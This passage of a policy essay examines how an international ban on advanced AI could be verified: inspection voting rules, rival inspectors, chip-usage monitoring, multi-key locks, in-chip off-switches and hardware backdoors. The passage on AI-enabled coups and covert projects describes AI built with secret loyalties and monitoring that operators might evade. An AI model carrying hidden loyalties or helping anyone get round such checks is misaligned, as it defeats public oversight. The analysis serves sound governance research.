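The inspected country would keep some control, however, because Article X of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires its approval of the inspection team's members. The agency would prepare lists of acceptable inspectors in advance to avoid delays, but a government could try to keep the most capable inspectors off them.

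The IAEA's board also works without vetoes. Its 35 members have one vote each, and a simple majority decides most matters. Forethought notes that 13 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, so the leading powers always take part, but others can outvote them. In 1993 the board called on North Korea to admit inspectors to two suspected nuclear waste sites. North Korea refused, and the agency referred the case to the Security Council.

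A Security Council decision needs nine of 15 votes, with no permanent member voting against. The UN Charter requires a country to abstain from votes on the peaceful settlement of its own disputes, but not from votes on sanctions or force, where a permanent member most needs its veto.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has almost the opposite rule. Under *Article IX*, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all members of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. They may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the country requesting the inspection nor the country under suspicion may vote.

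The council has 41 members, and stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. If both countries in the dispute have seats, only the other 39 members can vote, so the inspection proceeds if at least nine of them do not vote to stop it, even if those nine abstain or are absent.

Scher and colleagues modelled the challenge inspections in the MIRI agreement on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. An inspection under the convention proceeds unless a large majority objects, but a single council member can stop one under the MIRI agreement.

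As far as is publicly known, no government has requested a chemical weapons challenge inspection, so the council has never voted under this rule. Governments have had reasons to request one. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations without asking for an inspection, and Cuba accused the United States of violations at Guantanamo Bay. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) cites researchers who documented at least 336 chemical attacks in the Syrian civil war and attributed about 98% of them to the government.

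Governments may have feared retaliation or the embarrassment of finding nothing. In Syria they also had other ways to investigate. The rule may still have deterred some cheating, but its record can't show how a great power would respond to an inspection it could not veto.

The same council can act against a great power's wishes. It needs a two-thirds majority on matters of substance, according to NTI, an American non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction. That means 28 votes. In July 2020 it approved a decision on Syria's use of chemical weapons by 29 to 3, with 9 abstentions, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Russia had repeatedly protected Syria with its veto in the Security Council, but it could not stop this decision. However, the decision passed with only one vote more than it needed, and it would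 be far harder to assemble a majority against the United States than against Syria.

### One request under six rules

Suppose China suspects that an undeclared building on an American air base contains 20,000 AI chips and asks for an inspection, but the United States objects. Assume that both countries belong to each body, each body has authority over the base, and every member entitled to vote does.

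| Rule | Votes needed | If only the United States objects | Other members it must win over to stop the inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | 2 of 2 | Blocked | None |
| Intelsat for AGI | More than half, or two-thirds if this counts as enforcement | Blocked | None |
| UN Security Council | 9 of 15, with no permanent member against | Blocked | None |
| Draft treaty | 8 of 15 | Goes ahead | 7 |
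| IAEA board | 18 of 35 | Goes ahead | 17 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | None, unless 31 of 41 object | Goes ahead | 31 |

The assumption about authority overstates the IAEA's power, since its agreement with the United States covers only sites that the US government offers. A majority vote is of little use if the text already exempts the country concerned.

The last column also shows how much support the United States would need to protect a suspected site. Under the draft treaty, it would need seven supporters on a council of 15, and it might well find them because it has many allies. Under the chemical rule, it would need the support of almost four-fifths of the countries allowed to vote.

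Even if the council voted for an inspection, the United States could turn the inspectors away under any of these rules. It already claims a right in its own law to refuse inspections under the chemical convention. But refusing an inspection the council had ordered would be an open violation. Other governments would find it easier to justify sanctions, and members of Congress might ask what was in the building. If the United States had a veto, it could block the inspection without breaking any rule.

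The speed of an inspection also affects how much a country can hide. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected country can get as little as 12 hours' warning before the team reaches its border, and it may shield sensitive equipment unrelated to chemical weapons. Technicians on the air base could erase a good deal of evidence in 12 hours, but they would struggle to remove 20,000 chips and their cooling equipment unseen. They would have much longer if the two governments first spent the five days that the MIRI agreement allows for an explanation.

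### What the strongest states would accept

A rule that allows inspections of the United States and China is useful only if they join. They are usually expected to insist on a veto, as the Soviet Union did when it rejected the Baruch Plan. Forethought cites a study by Blake and Payton of about 300 international organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. The study found that security organisations were more likely than others to require unanimity, which suggests that governments are less willing to be outvoted when their safety is at stake.

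The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence that great powers will sometimes accept inspections they cannot veto. All five permanent members of the Security Council joined it, although any other party could demand such an inspection. But they were giving up weapons they no longer valued much, and the United States kept a right under domestic law to refuse inspections. Under an AI ban, they would have to accept the same kind of inspections for a technology they consider vital.

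A rough calculation shows how much reluctance to join would be worth accepting in order to remove the vetoes. Suppose that with vetoes there is a 60% chance that both powers join and, if they do, a 30% chance that one of them uses its veto to hide a forbidden project. The chance of a ban that binds both is then 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%. If removing the vetoes cut the risk of a hidden project to 10%, a ban without them would be more likely to bind both powers as long as the chance of both joining stayed above 0.42 / 0.9, or about 47%. That threshold would be lower for anyone who thinks a ban with an exempt enforcer is worse than no ban. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but a modest drop in the chance of both joining would not be enough to justify the vetoes.

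Negotiators can set different voting rules for different decisions. Adding members to a council that decides by consensus makes both exceptions and inspections harder to approve, because each new member can block either. It would be safer to require wide agreement for exceptions and very little for inspections. The draft treaty partly does this, requiring ten of 15 votes for exceptions and eight for inspections.

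A small change to the MIRI agreement, removing the suspected member's vote on the inspection, could provide most of the same protection. China alone could then order an inspection of the Nevada building, and the United States could do the same in China, up to the limit of 20 a year. Each might find this easier to accept than a vote by 15 countries, because only its main rival could order an inspection there, and it would gain the same power in return. Japan and Brazil would gain less, since they would still need China's support to inspect the United States and US support to inspect China. The agreement would also have to stop a government from rejecting every proposed inspector.

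## Mutual inspection and shared control of hardware

Better voting rules help only while the ban authority stays honest. A government that does not trust the authority can check its rivals directly. One way is reciprocal inspection, in which governments send inspectors to each other's sites. The government can also insist on multi-party hardware control, under which chips or data centres either need the consent of several parties to run or can be disabled by a rival. A faction that captured the ban authority would still have to get past these checks.

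### How nuclear rivals inspected each other

In START I, their 1991 treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspect each other's bases and to share almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights, along with any equipment needed to read it. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites hundreds of inspections in the treaty's first few years. The INF Treaty had already let inspectors watch the gates of former missile factories around the clock. Inspectors could weigh all vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile and X-ray some of them, but could not enter the factories.

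New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Inspectors named the base they wanted to see only after landing in the country. At a missile base they chose one missile, and the hosts opened its nose so the inspectors could count the warheads. Covers hid the warheads' design, so the inspectors learned little beyond the number.

The two countries carried out 328 of these inspections before the pandemic interrupted them in March 2020. Russia refused to resume them in August 2022 and suspended its part in the treaty six months later, so neither country inspected the other's bases during roughly the last six years of the treaty. Either government could end the inspections at any time, but not without the other knowing.

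Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other's nuclear sites for more than 30 years. In the 1980s both were enriching uranium at plants that no international inspector visited, and neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their presidents first invited each other to plants that had been secret. In 1991 the two governments set up a joint agency, ABACC, which sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine sites and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. The IAEA also inspects both countries and draws its own conclusions, so they could not simply agree to overlook each other's violations.

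This is encouraging evidence that rivals can open sensitive plants to each other. But neither country had a bomb to give up, and both had recently left military rule. In 2004 Brazil also refused to let IAEA inspectors see its centrifuges in full, because it wanted to protect their design. Brazil and the agency settled on a partial view.

Data centres would be harder to inspect than missile bases. Inspectors can count warheads by sight, but a chip used to train a forbidden model looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions.

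### Two signatures for each training run

To address this, the MIRI agreement would require written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector on site before any training run above 10^22 FLOP. The inspectors would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list, and either could demand changes or refuse approval. They could not take data or storage devices away. After training began, the agreement's technical body could ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if the model's abilities looked worrying.

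The inspectors would represent their own governments, so bribing the technical body's director-general would not be enough to get a run approved. However, the threshold is only 10^22 FLOP, which the cluster of 100,000 H100s described earlier would pass in about four minutes. Nearly every serious training run in the world would therefore need both inspectors, and the two governments would have to find many people who understand training code well enough to notice a trick.

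Those people could also remember good ideas and take them home, and Carlsmith expects governments to fear this kind of leak. The approved list should reduce the problem, because code that uses only listed techniques ought to contain fewer valuable secrets.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Approval covers only the runs that developers report. To find unreported runs at a declared data centre, inspectors need a record of how its chips were used over time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible scheme in which the operator declares every job, and devices outside the chips record the chips' power use or the data passing between them. Inspectors then rerun a sample of the declared jobs to see whether they produce the same results, and add up the computing time to see whether any is unaccounted for.

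The sample can be fairly small. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that k random checks find at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP would occupy the 100,000-chip cluster for about 7 hours, or 0.08% of a year. If the operator disguised it as permitted work, 3,200 checks spread evenly over the year would have about a 92% chance of finding it. This estimate assumes that a rerun always exposes a false record, which current methods cannot guarantee.

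*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device to detect tampering with the records. It would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and compute a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspectors would receive only the hashes. If they later challenged one, the operator would have to produce the matching data for a secure facility to check. A passive splitter in the optical fibre would let the operator see everything the inspectors received, so neither side would have to trust the other's processors.

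Nobody has built the device. A software simulation of part of it handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. Cankaya and colleagues point out that other engineers have built comparable traffic filters that run at full speed, and expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months.

A cruder method is to limit the cables connecting groups of chips. With 2025 methods, training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished one does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else, enough to send out text but not to join a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code. The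 method will become less reliable as developers learn to train over slow connections.

Software can also infer what chips are doing from their power use and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that one set of classifiers recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. But nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against an operator who is trying to fool them, and a government running a covert project would try to.

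### Hardware that both sides can trust

Inspectors need somewhere to rerun the jobs. An American company would not send its code to a Chinese cluster, and China would not believe results from an American one. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, therefore proposes a data centre that both governments have verified, and simple monitoring devices in ordinary data centres. It concludes that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Its assumptions are deliberately pessimistic and include rapid progress in algorithms and military use of the chips. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing "a tall order".

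The main difficulty is that the state that makes the chips could tamper with them. An American agency, for example, might persuade Nvidia to include a backdoor. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) explains that saboteurs would most plausibly add malicious circuits during design or manufacture, and can make them stay inactive in ordinary tests and activate only under rare conditions.

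Governments have good reason to worry about back doors in foreign hardware. For decades the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss firm that sold rigged encryption machines to more than 100 governments. The Soviet Union and China never bought them. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied the allegation, but a denial would not satisfy a government whose security depended on those chips.

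*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the defences, finds that no single technique gives enough protection, and recommends using several layers. Inspectors could, for example, choose chips at random, scan their circuits and compare them with a published design, though Baker and colleagues list that comparison as an unsolved problem. Cankaya's approach avoids some of the difficulty by letting each side supply its own devices and watch the other's. Ansari suggests a lower standard, under which hardware should reveal tampering even if it cannot prevent it. The IAEA already works this way, with more than 23,000 seals on nuclear equipment and material.

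### Locks that need several keys

A lock on the chips could prevent a forbidden training run instead of detecting it afterwards. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes chips that start a large training run only after every party has approved it with a cryptographic signature, which is "akin to distributing a veto". *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that one central authority issue the licences instead. That would be simpler, but whoever captured the authority could license their own project.

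The same idea can protect a finished model, as in Forethought's plan to divide custody of the weights. The standard way to divide a key, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides it in a curve. If any three of five holders should be able to recover the key s, a computer picks random numbers a and b and gives each holder one point on

f(x) = s + ax + bx².

Three points determine the curve, and the key is its value at x = 0. For every possible key, there is a curve that passes through any two of the points, so two holders together learn nothing about the key. The organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names protects the backup of its master key in a similar way, and needs five of seven holders to recover it.

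Splitting a key between parties is a well-established technique, but it protects a model only if nobody has already copied it. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that the weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and that a state may be unable to prove it has deleted every copy. A government that trained the model before splitting the key could easily keep a copy, so the lock would have to be in place before training began.

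### How many keys to require

Requiring more keys makes misuse harder but also makes it easier for one government to block legitimate work. Suppose a faction has a 20% chance of capturing each key-holder, by bribery, hacking or a change of government, and the captures are independent. If three of five keys are enough, the chance that the faction gets at least three is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.8%.

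The last column below assumes instead that each holder has a 20% chance of refusing a legitimate request.

| Keys needed | Chance that a faction can misuse the system | Chance that refusals block a legitimate request |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 4% | 36% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 67% |

MIRI's rule on training runs works like a two-of-two lock, except that people rather than chips give the approvals. By these figures, it would stop over a third of legitimate runs. MIRI would probably accept that, since it wants very little training to happen, but a project meant to produce medicines or safety research could hardly work that way. A three-of-five lock looks much better for such a project, though it is slightly less secure.

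Independence is the weak assumption. Allies share intelligence, buy equipment from the same firms and depend on the same protector. Keep each holder's risk at 20%, but suppose there is a 10% chance of one event that captures all five, such as American pressure on every ally or a flaw in the devices that store their keys. Each holder's separate risk is then about 11%, and the chance of misuse when all five must consent is

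0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11⁵ ≈ 10%.

That is about 300 times higher than before, and requiring only three keys barely raises it, to 11%. Two rivals with independent risks would be safer than five such allies. The nine founding members of Forethought's Intelsat for AGI are the United States and eight countries that mostly rely on it for defence, so dividing custody of the weights among them probably protects much less than the same number of independent keys would. Adding a country outside that group would help more than adding another ally, though that country would also refuse more often.

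### Off-switches in a rival's hands

Plan A would give each great power a way to stop the other's newer data centres. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that American chips might need a regular code from China to keep working, and Chinese chips a code from the United States. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains why the chips should need permission to keep running instead of stopping on command. The owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block a stop command, but blocking a permission would only switch the chip off sooner. The paper also suggests that each permission could require signatures from all or most of a group of governments.

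*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of separate security blocks in each chip, so that an attacker would have to defeat many of them. According to Ansari, each block would control a piece of essential circuitry and count down a usage allowance. If the allowance ran out before a valid licence arrived, the block would make the chip fail. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

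The longer a licence lasts, the more computing a cheating government could do after its rivals stopped signing. With a 30-day licence, a government with 100,000 H100s could finish a run of about 10^26 FLOP. To keep the run below MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, the licence would have to last less than 7 hours. But with a licence that short, a failed connection or a diplomatic quarrel could shut down hospitals and banks that relied on the chips before anyone had time to fix the problem.

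*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that states could take turns putting such locks on small batches of their chips instead of locking them all at once. If the United States locked 1% of its chips and waited for China to do the same before locking more, it would never have more than one extra batch locked. The Baruch Plan had no comparable way to share the risk of going first.

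### Data centres on foreign soil

Kokotajlo also proposes a method that needs no new technology, for governments that suspect an off-switch has a back door. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada, next to the United States. If the agreement collapsed, each could send troops to seize the other's sites. He expects the staff to destroy the chips first, so that neither side would have them. He thinks such seizures would be less likely to start a world war than Chinese missile strikes on data centres in Virginia.

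Mongolia and Canada might refuse, and many of their citizens would probably object to becoming a target. Kokotajlo replies that other countries would volunteer in return for money, access to the data centres or part ownership of them. A host could also seize or destroy the chips, which would give it power over AI that it could not get otherwise. He considers this a large concession and expects hard bargaining over who gets that power. American politicians may find this arrangement harder to accept than Mongolians would.

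### Readiness in 2026

| Check | State of development | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Rival inspectors on site | Ready | Enough experts, and consent to enter |
| Foreign data centres | Technically ready | Willing hosts and time to build |
| Divided keys for stored weights | In use for other secrets | Protection while the model runs |
| Software that classifies chip use | Works when operators cooperate | Tests against deliberate evasion |
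| Hashing of data-centre traffic | Design and partial simulation | A working device |
| Jointly verified data centre | Proposal | Hardware that both sides trust |
| Off-switches inside chips | Detailed designs | Secure prototypes and new chips |
| Multi-key locks on training | Concept | A prototype, and rules for holders who do not answer |

Some of the necessary technology already exists. Nvidia's H100 can prove which software it has loaded, and Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock. The start-up TamperSec is developing enclosures that detect tampering with AI hardware, according to a job notice posted by jonathan h. But a product that keeps out ordinary hackers may not withstand a government with a laboratory and unlimited, unsupervised access to the chip.

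Ansari cites an estimate that secure controls inside chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely. Work that began now would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, well after the date by which Kokotajlo sees an even chance of fully automated AI research. Equipment added to existing chips could arrive sooner. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years. 80,000 Hours reports that Plan A's first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

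Governments that wanted a ban next year would have to rely mostly on people. Barnett says that if they could not trust the monitoring, they could switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. This check is about as reliable as any could be, and it requires no new technology. But it would end the useful work those chips were doing, so governments would be tempted to settle for weaker monitoring.

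### Undeclared chips, collusion and seizure

These checks apply only to hardware that inspectors know about. A hidden cluster of older chips would have no off-switch and no foreign inspector present to sign. Scher warns that monitoring how chips run existing models would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant cluster, because running a model takes relatively few chips. Barnett adds that states may refuse to let inspectors count the chips at military sites, which would leave the same gap as the nuclear powers' voluntary offers to the IAEA.

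Locks also do nothing if the key-holders agree to misuse them. American and Chinese inspectors could both approve a joint project, and each government could keep sending the other its codes. Designers usually respond by involving more parties. Baker and colleagues want several parties to approve any enforcement action, so that nobody can use the monitoring system to coerce others. For the same reason, a third country could hold a key to large training runs. A less demanding safeguard, based on ABACC's example, is to let an outside body see the same evidence even if it can't stop anything. Japan or Brazil would then at least know what the United States and China had approved.

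A host country can seize a foreign data centre, and so can a neighbour with an army. Kokotajlo recommends both foreign sites and rival-held off-switches, but in their simplest form they would work badly together. If American chips in Mongolia needed only a Chinese code to keep running, China could capture the site and run the chips itself by continuing to send the code, unless the American staff destroyed the chips first. Requiring a code from each government would solve this, since the United States could stop sending its own as soon as the troops arrived. China would then have to break the locks on the chips before it could use them, and how long that would take depends on security hardware that nobody has tested against a state.

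## Whether power would be less concentrated without a ban

A ban whose enforcers might cheat could still be the safer choice if power would be even more concentrated without it. MIRI makes this argument in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher and his co-authors concede that governments could turn parts of their plan against citizens, such as monitoring training runs and tracking researchers. But they think the present course carries "far greater authoritarianism risk". If it continues, they say, a private company will probably build the first superintelligence, perhaps with help from government agencies, and "perhaps 1-10 individuals" would control it with very little public oversight.

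They do not explain how they got that number. It is presumably a count of the people who could tell the system what to do, such as a chief executive and a few directors or officials. The number is plausible for a company, since Forethought also warns that a chief executive with AGI could outwit the board or start ignoring it.

The reply compares a race that produces a superintelligence with a ban that prevents one, which obviously favors the ban. But if an enforcer cheated and built a superintelligence, one to ten people might well control that one too, and the public would know less about them than about the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. The comparison therefore depends on how likely each outcome is.

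### How a race could end in rule by a few

In an April 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson and two colleagues at Forethought described how a few people could take over a country. Advanced AI could replace the soldiers, police and civil servants who might otherwise refuse to help. A head of state might openly make military AI loyal to himself, an insider at a company might build in a secret loyalty, or a small group might have sole use of AI far better than anyone else's.

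A ban would do most about the last of these dangers, because it would stop a company from building a private lead. It would do less about the first, because the MIRI agreement lets governments keep running existing models, and a president might be able to build a loyal force from them.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make a similar argument against people who want the United States to win the race in order to protect liberal democracy. The case for racing depends on a superintelligence being able to defeat any foreign army. If it could, whoever controlled it would have the same advantage over everyone else at home, and a coup would be far more likely to succeed. Katzke and Futerman would want the AI to put constitutional principles above its operators' orders, as a soldier should refuse an illegal command. But developers in a race work quickly and in secret, so the public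 would have no say in whom the AI obeyed.

This is a good answer to supporters of a race, but it relies on their assumption that AI will improve in a sudden leap. Katzke and Futerman accept that if progress were gradual, its benefits would probably spread across borders, and rivals would see a leader pulling away in time to spy on its project or attack it. Their warning also applies to an enforcer that breaks a ban. A covert government project would be at least as secret as a race, and the people running it would threaten American democracy at least as much.

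### How concentrated AI is today

A few companies already control the most advanced AI. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything the public can use. An unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unsolved for more than 150 years. Staff are now debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use and give some outsiders only products built on them. Even if its motive was safety, a company that did this would have sole use of its best AI, which is the situation Davidson and his colleagues warn about.

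Models that the public can use are much closer together. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes models whose weights anyone can download and counts the days since a closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026.

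Both figures probably understate the gap. Raschka points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis on LessWrong, found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on tests with secret ones. The secret tests are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

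Business use of AI is also concentrated among a few suppliers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supplied 88% of the language-model use that businesses build into their own software. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which measures every layer of the AI industry on one index, finds that concentration rises from the models towards the chips and raw materials behind them. More model companies would therefore not remove the power of the few firms and governments that control the hardware.

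### The case for leaving rivals in place

Opponents of a ban see the same market as a set of checks on power. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, rejects the idea that "the only safe path is an extreme concentration of power" and argues that hoping that an absolute power will be benevolent has not turned out well in the past. According to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*, he presents wide distribution as a safeguard against concentrated power. Meta would profit from wide distribution, but his historical point is fair, and it applies to a ban authority with its own laboratory as much as to a dominant company.

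Open-weight models add to the number of rivals because other organisations can run and modify them. They are also now good enough to compete with leading models. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the model scored 55 on one widely used index at its launch in October, ahead of leading models from OpenAI and Google and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58.

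*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that, on many measures of ability, a developer that outspends its competitors by orders of magnitude gets only a temporary advantage, because better hardware and algorithms keep raising what a small budget can buy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that some analysts also expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

A ban would weaken these checks. Companies and countries that obeyed it would stop improving their models, and the progress that lets followers catch up would mostly stop too. The enforcer would still have its chips and engineers. Rival states could still respond with their armies, spies and nuclear weapons, but they would have no recent AI of their own to use against an enforcer that cheated.

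A copy of a good model does not make its owner a serious rival, which weakens this case. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. A leader with a hundred times more chips could run a hundred times as many copies of an equally good model. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* also warns that some abilities depend on staying ahead of an opponent, such as how fast an attacker can exploit a flaw or how many targets it can hit at once. A small developer three months behind may have nearly the same test scores and still lose such a contest badly.

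Dean Ball, now head of strategic futures at OpenAI, warned that a ban could create a cartel, but he also opposes the other extreme. Krywko quotes his view that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". Ball would presumably accept a handful of competing companies, which is roughly what exists today.

### Four measures of concentration

The table has separate entries for a ban that every party obeys and a ban that a single enforcer breaks, because the two bans differ from each other at least as much as either differs from no ban.

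| | No ban | Ban that everyone obeys | Ban with one covert project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent holders of the most advanced AI | A few American companies, with Chinese and open-weight developers behind them | Everyone who had such a model when the ban began | One government |
| Size of the lead | Months on public models, unknown on private ones | Roughly fixed when the ban begins | Possibly years |
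| Visibility | Good for released models, poor for internal ones | Good at declared sites | Poor |
| Who could reverse a seizure of power | The company's own government, or rivals with similar AI | Any large member, by restarting its own programme | Rivals with older AI, idle chips and armed forces |

The number of holders without a ban depends on who is trying to seize power. The other American companies and the US government are all separate checks on a chief executive who tries it. They are much weaker checks on a president, since the government already gets early access to the strongest models and has shown that it can make a company withdraw one. Only foreign developers are outside its reach, and there are few of them. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped as well,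 the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. In practice, then, a world without a ban has two independent holders at the level of states.

Companies keep secrets less well than governments do. More than two dozen people told a journalist about Anthropic's and OpenAI's unreleased models, which would be remarkable for a classified project. But knowing that such a model exists does not allow outsiders to inspect it or limit its use, as they could at a declared site under a ban.

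Whether anyone could reverse a seizure of power is the most important of the four measures and the hardest to judge. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor widely spread AI is automatically safe, and that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the usual means of correction would fail. Katzke and Futerman argue that they would fail in the race because courts, voters and soldiers could not resist a system able to defeat a foreign army. The same reasoning would apply to a covert project that reached superintelligence under a ban. If either project fell short of superintelligence, a seizure of power would be harder to reverse under a ban in one respect, because nobody else would have comparable AI, and easier in another, because other governments would already have agreed that such a project justified an attack.

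### Speed and durability

The length of a lead matters less than how much progress the leader makes during it. Suppose a developer's work becomes ten times faster once AI does its research, and a rival 93 days behind gets the same boost when it reaches that point. By then the leader has made 930 days (about two and a half years) of progress at the old rate. If the boost is twofold, the leader has made about six months of progress.

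Suppose that everyone else has stopped and a covert project works at a third of the normal speed for five years. It ends up 20 months ahead, a much bigger lead than the leader would gain in the gradual race but a smaller one than in the fast race. These figures are invented, and the covert project might also speed up, though a shortage of chips would limit it. The comparison illustrates why people tend to fear the ban if they expect gradual progress and the race if they expect an intelligence explosion.

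The other important belief is how likely the ban is to hold. Let a be the chance that one group gains lasting control of advanced AI if there is no ban. Let f be the chance that a covert project finishes before the ban ends, m the chance that it then gives its owner lasting control, and w the chance that some group gains such control after a ban that held. A ban makes lasting control by one group less likely if

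fm + (1 − f)w < a.

For illustration, take a = 60%, m = 80% and w = 30% if progress is fast, and a = 15%, m = 40% and w = 8% if it is gradual.

| | No ban | Durable ban (f = 10%) | Fragile ban (f = 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 60% | 35% | 55% |
| Gradual progress | 15% | 11% | 24% |

On these figures, only a fragile ban in a world of gradual progress makes a monopoly more likely. But this result depends heavily on w, which is about half of a in both rows on the assumption that governments use the time to agree on how to share or restrain advanced AI. If they wasted it, w would equal a, and the ban would help only if m < a, meaning that a successful cheat would be less likely to keep control than the winner of an open race. That seems unlikely, since the cheat's rivals would have stopped work. Scher and colleagues suggest that leaders could refuse to lift the restrictions until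 they had dealt with the concentration of power, but they do not say what would count as dealing with it.

The speed of AI progress also affects how long a ban would last. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* concludes that states have more reason to cooperate when the winner's advantage is small. A ban should therefore be hardest to keep if a short lead could decide everything, which is when it would prevent the most monopolies. It should last longest if progress is gradual, but it would then prevent few.

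Governments could make a ban more durable by dismantling AI chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues think a country that openly broke such a ban might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others plenty of time to stop it. They decided against dismantling partly to preserve the safe use of existing AI. Starting a ban early would also help, because an enforcer that already had a large secret AI facility when the ban began would have much less left to hide. In 2025 they thought that such state-run facilities probably did not exist yet, but they expected this might change as governments realised what superintelligence could mean for their power.
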